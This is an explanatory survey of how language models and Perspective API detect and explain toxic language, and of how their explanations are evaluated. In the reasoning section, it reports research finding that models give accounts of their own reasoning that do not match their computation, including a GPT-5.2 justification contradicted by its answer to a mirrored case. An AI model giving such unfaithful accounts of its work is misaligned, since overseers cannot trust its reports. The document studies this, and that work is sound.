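# How Language Models Detect and Explain Toxic Language, and How Their Explanations Are Evaluated

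## What toxicity detection and toxicity explanation mean

Toxicity detection means automatically deciding whether a text is hateful, abusive or offensive. Social media companies and forum operators use it to sort more text than people could read. Toxicity explanation means stating why a text deserves that judgment. Moderators need these reasons when they decide whether to remove a post, and so do users who want to appeal. Both tasks now rely largely on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

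### Toxicity, hate speech and offensive language

*A Position Paper on Toxic Reasoning* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) uses "toxic language" as an umbrella term for hate speech, abusive language and offensive language. Hate speech is the narrower category of language that attacks people on the basis of a protected characteristic such as race, religion or gender. Offensive language is rude, vulgar or insulting, and need not concern a group.

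Hate speech and offensive language share much of their vocabulary, so word lists separate them badly. For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues collected tweets containing terms from a public list of hate speech, and at least three crowd workers labeled each one. By majority vote, the workers labeled only 5% of 24,802 tweets as hate speech and 76% as offensive but not hateful. Some of the offensive tweets quoted rap lyrics. The workers also tended to label racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but sexist ones as only offensive, so the distinction depended partly on who was labeling.

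Researchers have never agreed on one set of definitions. Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, point out that some messages count as hate speech under one group's guidelines and as merely derogatory or offensive under another's. Google defines toxicity in Perspective API, its widely used scoring service, as language that may drive someone out of a discussion. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, instead count hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment as toxic. Results on different "toxicity" datasets may therefore concern rather different things.

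### Explicit and implicit toxicity

Waseem and colleagues also introduced a distinction between explicit and implicit abuse that much later work has adopted. Explicit abuse is unambiguous in its potential to be abusive, for example because it contains a slur, while implicit abuse works through ambiguous terms, sarcasm or insinuation. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) gives "You are worthless and don't deserve to be here" as an example of explicit abuse and "Someone of your background must find this task challenging" as an example of implicit abuse.

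An invented example of the second type is "You can always tell when one of them has moved into the building." The sentence contains no slur, and its meaning depends on who "them" refers to. If the neighbors have been discussing immigrants, it is a remark about the whole group that hints their arrival is bad news, but if they have been discussing trombone players, it is a mild joke. Someone who sees only the sentence cannot tell which it is, and even people who have read the whole thread may disagree about how much the writer meant by it.

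Implicit cases are common, but their share varies by dataset. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) reports that about 87% of the hate speech in the Implicit Hate Corpus is implicit. The share is roughly a third in a collection of offensive tweets and in another of toxic comments.

### Detection as classification

Researchers usually treat detection as classification, in which a program receives a text and returns one label from a fixed list. Annotators first read at least a few thousand examples and label each according to a written definition. When they disagree, researchers usually use the majority label. A learning program then adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, after which it can label unannotated texts. The classifier that Davidson and colleagues built took in weighted counts of words and short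 word sequences, along with measures of grammar, sentiment and readability, and returned a probability for each of the three categories.

A general-purpose language model can do the same job without special training if it is given written instructions, called a prompt. The prompts in *Jagged Judges* (2026) assign the model the role of a toxicity judge, supply a policy and ask for either a verdict or a rating from 1 to 5. The policy covers coded language and dog whistles, and it exempts academic discussion and quotation for analysis. With this approach, a platform can change its policy just by editing a paragraph. But according to Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive, so platforms tend to reserve it for the difficult ones.

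Many classifiers return a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a text is labeled toxic. Atil and colleagues tested thresholds for Perspective API on a small set of examples and chose 0.20. If the sentence about the building scored 0.30, it would be labeled toxic under their threshold but harmless under a threshold of 0.50. A lower threshold catches more toxic texts but also flags more harmless ones.

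### Accuracy, F1 and agreement

If annotators consider ten of 100 comments toxic, and a classifier flags ten comments but only five of the annotators' ten, it has five hits, five false alarms and five misses. It correctly leaves the other 85 harmless comments unflagged.

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right, here 90 out of 100. That sounds respectable until one notices that a classifier which never flags anything would also score 90%. F1 avoids this trap by ignoring the harmless comments that the classifier left alone. It combines precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic (5 of 10), with recall, the share of toxic comments that the classifier found (5 of 10):

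F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.5

The classifier that never flags anything finds no toxic comments, and its F1 is 0.

An average over several categories can hide poor performance on a rare one. Davidson and colleagues reported an overall F1 of 0.90, but for hate speech, precision was 0.44 and recall was 0.61, which gives an F1 of about 0.51. Hate speech made up so little of the data that these errors barely affected the overall score.

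Now replace the classifier with a second annotator who flags the same ten comments that it did. The two people agree on 90 comments out of 100, but much of that agreement comes free, since both consider most comments harmless. If someone shuffled their labels at random, they would still disagree on only about 18. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, compares the disagreement that researchers observe with the disagreement that chance would produce:

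alpha = 1 − 10/18.1 ≈ 0.45

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Atil and colleagues reached 0.56 for toxicity after three rounds of training their annotators, and they cite figures between 0.46 and 0.64 for three earlier datasets. The 92% that Davidson and colleagues report comes from the crowdsourcing platform's own agreement score, so it is not directly comparable with these figures. With agreement at this level, some of the answers counted as model errors will be defensible readings that most annotators did not choose.

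### Three forms of explanation

A moderator who saw only the label "toxic" on the sentence about the building would still have to ask who "them" refers to. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets of explanations and found three main forms: marked words, structured statements and free text. Here is how each might look if the thread had been about immigrants.

| Output | Example |
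|---|---|
| Label | Implicit hate |
| Span rationale (marked words) | "one of them" |
| Structured statement | Target: immigrants. Implied claim: their arrival makes a building worse. Writer's attitude: believes the claim. |
| Free-text explanation | "Them" refers to the immigrants under discussion. The sentence treats them as outsiders who are easy to spot, and suggests that a building gets worse when they move in. |

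A span rationale consists of the words in a text that a person or model marks as the grounds for a label. It is quick to read and works well when a single word makes the text toxic. It works badly for the sentence about the building. The words "one of them" are harmless in most sentences, so marking them does not explain what is wrong with this one, and neither does marking the whole sentence. Schouten and colleagues argue that spans become too vague to be useful once toxicity is implicit or depends on context. In a third of the TRuST cases with marked spans, the span was the entire sentence, which suggests that annotators often gave up on picking out specific toxic words.

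Structured statements use ordinary language within fixed constraints, such as a set of fields to fill in. Schouten and colleagues propose separating the content of an implication from the writer's attitude toward it. For example, a writer may believe that immigrants are a nuisance or may want them gone, and a moderator might treat the two differently. The fields also make it harder to avoid saying who the target is, because whoever fills them in has to name one or leave a visible blank.

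A free-text explanation has no such constraints. It can include background knowledge that the text leaves out, which implicit toxicity requires, but the same freedom also allows false claims. Kath and colleagues illustrate the method with "He's one of those people." In their example, the model generates an explanation that the phrase refers to a specific minority group and implies that its members are undesirable, and it classifies the sentence as hate speech. The sentence as printed mentions no minority, so a reader cannot tell whether the group came from the surrounding conversation or from the model's guess.

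Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that hate speech annotators may also give different labels and reasons for the same text, depending on their backgrounds and values. Scoring a model against a single reference explanation then penalizes it for reasons that another competent annotator would have given.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output.

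A classifier trained on posts in which "one of them" nearly always appeared in attacks on immigrants might flag any text that contains the phrase, including "one of them is a cellist." If a second program wrote fluent explanations for the classifier's decisions, it might produce the free-text entry in the table above for the sentence about the building. A moderator would find that explanation convincing, but it has nothing to do with why the classifier flagged the sentence. A faithful explanation would be "this text contains the phrase 'one of them'." Few moderators would accept that as a reason to remove anything, but it would be much more useful to an engineer because it reveals the fault.

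Asking people to rate explanations therefore measures plausibility, as does comparing the words a model marked with the words people marked. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgment, because people who could recognize a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. They extend the warning to tests of usefulness. Their fictional example is a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because highlighted punctuation would alert them to wrong answers, even though no highlight reflects how the system reached its answer.

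Faithfulness is harder to measure. Researchers cannot directly compare an explanation with the model's decision process, so they rely on indirect tests, such as changing the input and checking whether the output changes as it should if the explanation is faithful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, considers it unclear whether current tests for free-text explanations measure faithfulness or something narrower, such as whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that perfectly faithful explanations exist, since any explanation simplifies, and prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task.

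### Three senses of "reasoning"

Explanation is harder to define for modern language models because they produce so much text about their own answers. Researchers use "reasoning" for the computation inside a model, the text it writes before answering (its chain of thought), and the justification it gives for an answer. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

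Sun distinguishes systems that predict and then explain from systems that explain and then predict. A justification written after the model outputs "toxic" cannot have caused that label. An explanation written first can influence the label, but the label might have been the same without it.

A model's justification for an answer can be very different from the computation that produced it, as an example from arithmetic shows. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It found that one path estimates the rough size of the sum and another works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, but the two accounts plainly differ. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations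 people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

A model's chain of thought also does not always match its internal computation. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still writing, and used another language model to judge when the text had reached an answer. On general-knowledge questions, the classifiers could often predict DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-OSS's answers well before the text showed them. On graduate-level science questions, this gap almost vanished for DeepSeek-R1 and shrank for GPT-OSS. Judging a post that contains a slur may be like answering the easier general-knowledge questions, and judging the sentence about the building may be like answering the harder science questions. This is a guess, since neither test involved toxicity.

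A better answer after a chain of thought doesn't prove that the content of the text caused the improvement, because writing more words also gives a model more computation. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) cites experiments in which meaningless filler preserved much of the gain on some tasks. So if a toxicity classifier improves when it writes out reasons first, the improvement is evidence about its labels, and the reasons still need to be tested separately.

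Written justifications can still help predict a model's behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar case. The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and questions about health, business and ethics, with other language models as the observers. The explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the observers' errors, and they helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 answered that a car should drive straight on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it answered that the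 car should swerve, which contradicts that principle.

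## How Perspective API became the standard measure of toxicity

Most systems that detect toxic language have never produced explanations that could be tested. Perspective API, the most influential of them, returns scores without reasons. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 and will close it on December 31, 2026. Its toxicity score became the default measure in research, which is part of why the field focused more on labels than on explanations.

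### What the service returns

An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another. A newspaper's comment system can send Perspective a reader's comment and receive a score between 0 and 1 for each of six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. Researchers mostly use only the toxicity score. Perspective can also score parts of a text separately, which shows roughly where the problem is but not what it is.

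Jigsaw has replaced the underlying model over the years. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe a version that reads text as raw bytes instead of looking words up in a fixed vocabulary, so it handles misspellings, emojis and disguised slurs better. They trained it on 38 million labeled records in 18 languages, weighted heavily toward English, and kept it small so it would respond quickly.

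### Why it spread

Perspective API launched when platforms needed to sort far more text than their moderators could read. Online harassment campaigns had drawn wide attention, and in 2017 Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and its users included the New York Times and Vox Media.

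Perspective suited researchers just as well. It was free, worked on unprepared text and returned a score in about a tenth of a second. At that speed, a researcher with a large enough quota could score more than 800,000 comments a day by sending them one after another. Jigsaw also documented the service better than most companies do and gave away training data through public competitions. Its *Research* page lists about two million comments from a defunct commenting platform and 160,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages. As a result, many of the classifiers that researchers compared with Perspective were also trained on Jigsaw's labels.

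Perspective then became part of the standard tests for language models. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how often these models produce toxic text, including in response to harmless prompts. The analysis covered at least 80 gigabytes of text, far too much for human annotators, so the researchers used Perspective. They scored sentences from web pages, took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale and cut each sentence in half. A model writes 25 short continuations of each first half, and Perspective scores every continuation.

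The benchmark reports the highest score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts, and the share of prompts that lead to at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. For GPT-3, that share was 87% for toxic prompts and 50% for non-toxic ones. Gehman and colleagues also checked Perspective against their own judgments. They agreed with it less often on machine-written text, which is what the benchmark scores, than on web text. The agreement rate was 80% on 100 texts written by GPT-2 and 88% on 100 web documents.

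*GLaM* (2021), which presents a large language model from Google, uses the same prompts and scorer. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public leaderboard that had tested 37 models by early 2023, also uses them. By then, anyone who wanted to compare a new model's toxicity with that of earlier models needed a Perspective score, even if they didn't think it was the best measure.

Hartmann and colleagues searched three literature databases, followed up citations and found 241 papers that had used or studied the service:

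| Main use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline for comparison with other detectors | 83 |
| Evaluating the output of language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discourse | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Critiques of the service itself | 18 |

One author sorted the papers by hand. A language model that also sorted them agreed on the type of use about 80% of the time, so the exact split is somewhat uncertain. Still, roughly 140 of the papers used Perspective to measure toxicity, so any error in its scores directly affected their findings or training data.

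The 83 baseline comparisons were a limited test of whether Perspective measures toxicity. Some used datasets labeled for hate speech or offensive language instead of toxicity. Others used toxicity labels, but these usually came from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. Perspective could score well on labels from that scheme even if the scheme captured toxicity poorly.

### Filtering and grading with the same tool

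Developers often remove toxic documents from a language model's training data. If they use Perspective for this, and it wrongly gives high toxicity scores to friendly texts that mention gay people, they will remove many of those texts, and the resulting model will write about gay people less often or less well. If they then use Perspective to grade the model, it will score better than it would have without the filtering, partly because it avoids a subject that Perspective wrongly rates as toxic. The developers can't detect this loss from the score, because Perspective makes the same mistake in filtering and grading.

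In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind filtered a large web dataset with Perspective, trained models on what remained and tested them on RealToxicityPrompts. They say they chose Perspective as the filter because it most closely matched the automatic evaluation. Their strictest filter removed every document that scored above 0.05, which left 22% of the dataset. The share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 87% to 41%.

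Human raters confirmed that the models had become less toxic, but the remaining high scores were a much less reliable sign of toxicity. After Welbl and colleagues applied their strongest measures, the raters considered most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 harmless. Of the outputs that scored above 0.5 after the strictest filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay."

The filtered models also became worse at predicting text, more so for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. When prompted with tweets, the strictly filtered model was still more likely to produce text that Perspective rated as toxic after African-American English tweets (22%) than after white-aligned ones (14%), but human raters found no clear difference.

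Welbl and colleagues were aware of the problem. For a separate method that filtered a model's output during generation, they trained their own classifier so that they wouldn't use Perspective to both filter and evaluate the output. Hartmann and colleagues argue that others were less careful and that the loop is present in some of the field's most influential resources. They acknowledge that this claim rests on qualitative evidence and their literature search, and nobody has measured how much the loop distorted results overall.

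### What the toxicity score measures

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the annotation instructions let annotators label a comment toxic for either reason alone. "Holy shit, congratulations!" might count as rude but is unlikely to drive anyone away, so annotators could label it toxic even though it doesn't meet the definition. The requirement that a comment be likely to drive people away is itself questionable, since there is evidence that toxic posts also keep some readers engaged.

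The service also scores each text in isolation, so the sentence about the building gets the same score regardless of what the neighbors have been discussing. Other studies have found that it flags slurs that a group has reclaimed for its own use, as well as posts that argue against hate speech. Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation omits.

Ignoring context was easier to defend when Jigsaw built Perspective API. Jigsaw reports that in one of its studies, annotators changed a significant number of their judgments when they could see the surrounding conversation, but classifiers did not improve when given it. Leaving out context therefore had little effect on measured accuracy, though it limited what the score could mean.

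Researchers also used the score for concepts it was never meant to capture. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gervais and colleagues that compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of Congress with human judgments of political incivility. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. If precision and recall were equal, that would mean that only a third of the flagged tweets were uncivil and that Perspective found only a third of the uncivil ones. This result casts doubt on studies that used the score to measure incivility, but it is weak evidence of how well Perspective detects toxicity, because a politician can accuse an opponent of treason in polite language.

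### What a score of 0.9 means

Gehman and colleagues treated the score as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated it so that, for example, about 70% of texts scoring 0.7 would be toxic. But Jigsaw did this on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, as Hartmann and colleagues note, and toxic texts make up a much smaller share of real forums.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let *s* be the score and *π* the share of texts in a forum that are toxic. If the toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's dataset, the probability that a given text is toxic is

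p = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

RealToxicityPrompts cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of online content is abusive. Even if the true figure is 3%, a text with a score of 0.9 has only about a 22% chance of being toxic. At a score of 0.5, the threshold the paper uses, the chance is 3%, the same as for a text picked at random.

The score can still rank texts from more to less suspicious, which is enough for many purposes. Problems arise when researchers use a threshold to turn the score into a label and then count the results. Some used a threshold of 0.7, far above the one Atil and colleagues chose, and many papers did not report a threshold.

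### Silent retraining

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time to keep up with changes in language, but it gave users no way to request an older version and warned them that it could not announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of these updates by scoring old texts again.

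Pozzobon and colleagues first rescored RealToxicityPrompts, whose published scores dated from 2020. In February 2023, about 10,000 prompts no longer counted as toxic, while 232 had become toxic. The paper reports a 49% fall in the number of toxic prompts, but the counts in its table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. Of the 25,000 full sentences originally in the top quarter of the scale, only about 5,000 still scored that high.

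Many of the changes were corrections. The score for a prompt about Semen Padang Football Club, an Indonesian team, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one that began by describing arthropods as invertebrates fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The new version also detected some inventive compound swear words that the old one missed. Perspective had become a better classifier, but its new scores could no longer be compared with the old ones.

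HELM had added models at different times, so its leaderboard mixed scores from different versions of Perspective API. HELM had been running for only about six months when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs in April 2023. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of the 37 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its share fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. The models at the top barely moved. The differences were mostly small, but many models had such similar scores that small changes altered their order.

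Research on reducing toxicity had a similar problem, because new papers often copied the published results of older methods instead of rescoring their outputs. Rescoring the same text from one method published a few months earlier lowered its average worst-case toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%. Anyone who compared a new method with the published figure would have credited the new method with an improvement that came from Jigsaw's update.

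### The case for detection

Still, researchers and platforms had good reasons to concentrate on detection. A filter has to keep or remove each document, and the mildest filter that Welbl and colleagues tried left 311 million, too many for anyone to read a written reason for each. A comment system has to decide quickly whether to publish a comment or hold it for review. Labels are also easy to compare. Two classifiers can label the same thousand posts, and a few lines of code will show which agrees more often with the annotators. Written explanations are much harder to compare, and researchers still disagree about how to do it.

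Perspective was also better than most of the alternatives. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared Perspective's identity attack score, the closest match to hate speech, with popular open-source hate speech models. The test used random samples of tweets from a single day, September 21, 2022, with 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four countries. Three people labeled each tweet, and on average only 0.7% were hateful.

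The comparison used average precision, which is high when a model ranks hateful tweets above the others. A random ranking would score about 0.7%. Perspective scored 37.7% on French tweets, against 16% for the best open-source model, and 10.1% on English tweets, against 9%. It lost narrowly on German tweets and by a wide margin on tweets from Nigeria, where a specialized model scored 30.9% and Perspective 8.6%. Two small general-purpose language models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B, generally did worse than Perspective, though far stronger models now exist.

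These results are poor in absolute terms, and standard tests had given little indication of them. On HateCheck, a set of short test cases for hate speech detectors, Perspective scored 95.1% in English. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the models they tested make too many errors to remove posts automatically, but can help if people review the posts the models flag.

Perspective's faults are also unusually visible, and less open competitors may well have been worse. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw published its own bias tests and much of its data, while most of its commercial competitors revealed far less.

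### Which faults an explanation would expose

If Perspective had given reasons for its scores, some of its mistakes would have been obvious to the people who review flagged posts. If the 2020 version had marked the words behind its score for the football club, they could have spotted the problem at a glance. The same is true of "I am a gay man," which scored as toxic in Jigsaw's early tests. Such explanations help only if they are faithful to how the model reached its score, not merely plausible.

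Explanations would help less with missing context. An explanation might contain a wrong guess about who "them" refers to, and only a moderator who looked at the thread would catch it. A system that explains the posts it flags also gives moderators no information about the posts it misses, such as the polite accusation of treason.

Other faults do not show up in any single text. Researchers cannot learn from the reason for one score how often texts with that score are toxic, or whether last year's model would have returned the same score. The first requires calibration on realistic data, and the second requires access to fixed versions of the model. Outsiders can measure how often Perspective flags African-American English, but they cannot tell whether bias against the dialect comes from the annotators, their instructions or the texts they saw, because Jigsaw did not document these well enough.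 Marking the words that raised the score would not identify the cause.

The evaluation could also still be circular. If developers trained a model on another model's explanations and then had the model that wrote the explanations grade the results, mistakes shared by both models would again look like good performance.

Gehman and colleagues suggested in 2020 that future measures could include explanations, but most later work that used their benchmark kept the single toxicity score.

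### The closure

In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone tool of this kind and because the company's mission is changing. Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. Once Perspective is gone, researchers will no longer be able to follow Pozzobon and colleagues' recommendation to rescore old outputs before comparing them with new ones.

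To preserve some record of Perspective's scores, Hartmann and colleagues used it to score 77 datasets between May and August 2026 and released the results for 5.9 million texts. The service does not report which version of the model is running, so they recorded the time of each request instead. The archive will let researchers compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but not on others.

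Perspective's obvious replacements share some of its weaknesses. Detoxify, a popular open-source classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so it reflects that data's definition of toxicity. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but it can change the underlying model without changing the name that users request. Newer models such as Llama Guard accept a written policy, which makes the definition of toxicity explicit but leaves it to whoever writes the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues found no available classifier with both a fixed version and a clear statement of what it measures.

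Researchers were still using Perspective in its final year. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) used it to test whether training a model to reason makes it more toxic. The study gave about 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts to open models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. With a neutral system prompt, the ordinary instruction-following models had an average expected toxicity of 17.7%. The average was 41.9% for models trained on written examples of reasoning, 31.4% for those trained by reinforcement learning and 20.3% for those trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model.

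Comparing models within one study avoids the problem of silent retraining if the researchers score all the outputs at about the same time. But Kini and colleagues scored only the final outputs, not the reasoning before them, and the averages do not show what changed in the text. A model that adds new insults could score about the same as one that repeats the prompt's insults while discussing them.

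## HateXplain and the marking of words that justify a label

The simplest way to give a reason for a toxicity label is to mark the words that justify it. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first hate speech benchmark in which people marked words as well as choosing labels. Researchers can use it to check whether a model that labels a post correctly also picks out the words that people would. Models often pick out different words, but people don't reliably agree on which words to mark either.

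### How people marked the posts

Mathew and colleagues collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network with little moderation, using lists of hateful and offensive terms. They tried out 621 crowd workers and kept 253. Three workers labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and selected the groups it targeted, such as women, Jews or refugees. A majority labeled 5,935 posts hateful, 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal. Each worker chose a different label for the other 919 posts, which Mathew and colleagues left out of their analysis.

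Two or three workers then marked the words in each hateful or offensive post that could justify its label. They were not always the people who had labeled the post, so some may have been justifying a label they would not have chosen. On average, they marked between five and six words in a post of about 23. Much of the hate was explicit. The three words marked most often, two of them slurs, appear in 30% of the hateful posts.

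HateXplain's annotators disagreed a lot. The original paper reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 for the labels and gives no figure for the markings. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the markings. It doesn't explain why its figure for the labels is lower than the original paper's, but the difference might come from including different posts or treating the three classes differently.

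Other datasets mark toxic words without asking for a hate speech label. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition to find the words that made online comments toxic. According to *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), one team's account of its entry, the marked spans averaged 2.29 words, and 528 of 8,629 comments had no marked words. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) reports that almost 20% of the comments in the test data had none. Annotators marked no words in these comments even though people had judged them all toxic.

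*ToxiSpanSE* (2023) later marked toxic spans in programmers' comments on each other's code, and *MUTEX* (2026) marked them in Urdu text. Agreement on the Urdu spans was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, compared with 0.55 for the competition data. The example in *MUTEX* is a plain insult, "disgusting mindset," and agreement probably depends on how many of the texts are that easy to mark.

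### Comparing a model's words with people's

Mathew and colleagues took their measures of explanation quality from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that mark the evidence for their answers. The simplest of these compare the words a model marked with the words people marked.

Suppose annotators mark "one of them" in "You can always tell when one of them has moved into the building," and a model marks "one of them has moved." The overlap between the two markings, called intersection over union (IoU), is the number of words that both marked divided by the number that either marked:

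IoU = 3/5 = 0.6

DeYoung and colleagues count an overlap above 0.5 as a match. They then calculate an F1 score from the matches, which gives IoU-F1.

Token F1 instead counts individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The annotators also marked three of the model's five words, so its precision is 0.6. The model found all three of the annotators' words, so its recall is 1, and its token F1 is 0.75.

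If the model had marked only "them," the overlap would have been 1/3, which is too low to count as a match. Its IoU-F1 would have been the same as if it had marked "the building," although its token F1 would have been 0.5. Yet "them" is arguably the best single word to mark, since the whole sentence depends on who it refers to. A low IoU-F1 therefore doesn't show that a model picked irrelevant words.

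Many models give each word an importance score instead of marking some words and leaving others. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well these scores rank the words that people marked above the rest. Suppose people marked "them," "one" and "of," and the model's top four words are "them," "one," "moved" and "of," in that order. Precision is 1 at "them," 1 at "one" and 3/4 at "of." The average of these, about 0.92, approximates the area, which would be 1 for a perfect ranking.

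All three measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

### Removing the marked words

To test faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues change the text and run the model again. They use the probability *p* that the model assigns to the label it originally chose:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the marked words)

token sufficiency = p(full text) − p(marked words alone)

Suppose a classifier gives a 0.80 probability that the sentence about the building is hateful. The probability falls to 0.35 without the words "one of them" and is 0.60 with only those three words. Comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45, and token sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20.

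A high comprehensiveness score means that the marked words mattered to the prediction. A token sufficiency score near 0 means that the marked words alone were enough for the prediction. In this example, "one of them" accounts for most of the prediction, but the rest of the sentence contributes something. Either score can be negative. Negative token sufficiency means that the model became more confident when it saw only the marked words.

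These scores don't measure whether the reason is a good one. The faulty classifier that flags "one of them is a cellist" could get exactly these scores, and they would correctly show that it relied on the phrase.

Deleting words also creates unnatural text, such as "You can always tell when has moved into the building." The model's confidence might fall because the sentence is broken rather than because the missing words mattered. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, therefore replaced words instead of deleting them. They used a version of GPT-2 they had trained on harmless posts, so that the replacements would rarely be hateful.

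They calculated two scores for each word, necessity and sufficiency. A word's necessity is roughly the share of rewrites in which replacing it changes the label. Its sufficiency is the share in which the label stays the same when the word is kept and other words change. A higher sufficiency score here means the word is more sufficient, the reverse of DeYoung and colleagues' scale.

In "I hate women," the word "women" should have high necessity, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech. It should also have low sufficiency, because mentioning women isn't hateful in itself. Balkır and colleagues tested six classifiers based on BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, on hateful sentences about women and Muslims from HateCheck. In one classifier, the average sufficiency was 0.81 for "Muslims" and 0.29 for "women." That classifier also wrongly flagged 78% of neutral or positive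 statements about Muslims and 2% of those about women.

A single importance score does not always show this difference. SHAP, a common method for calculating such scores, gave "Muslims" almost the same importance in two other classifiers, 0.39 and 0.37. The classifier with a sufficiency score of 0.82 wrongly flagged 78% of the harmless statements about Muslims, while the one with a sufficiency score of 0.41 wrongly flagged 22%.

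Low necessity for the names of groups pointed to a different fault. The classifier with the lowest average also flagged 37% of abuse directed at objects, a category that includes "I really can't stand cauliflower." The tests covered only two groups and short sentences built from templates, but they show how deleting or replacing words can reveal errors that an engineer could fix.

### Similar accuracy, different words

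Muscato and colleagues list two BERT models that had almost the same accuracy on HateXplain, 0.698 and 0.696, but very different IoU-F1 scores, 0.120 and 0.539.

Mathew and colleagues trained the lower-scoring model, and Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained the other. Both groups took the model's marked words from its attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes when a part of the model combines information from the text. Both also used human markings in training. Mathew and colleagues averaged the annotators' markings and trained attention in the final layer to match. Eilertsen and colleagues trained just one of BERT's 144 attention heads, the components that calculate these weights, to favor words that at least half the annotators had marked. Their method, supervised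 rational attention (SRA), minimizes

total error = label error + α × marking error

where α sets how much the markings count.

| Model | Accuracy | IoU-F1 | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Token sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, labels only | 0.690 | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, averaged markings | 0.698 | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| Older recurrent network, averaged markings | 0.629 | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
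| BERT, SRA | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

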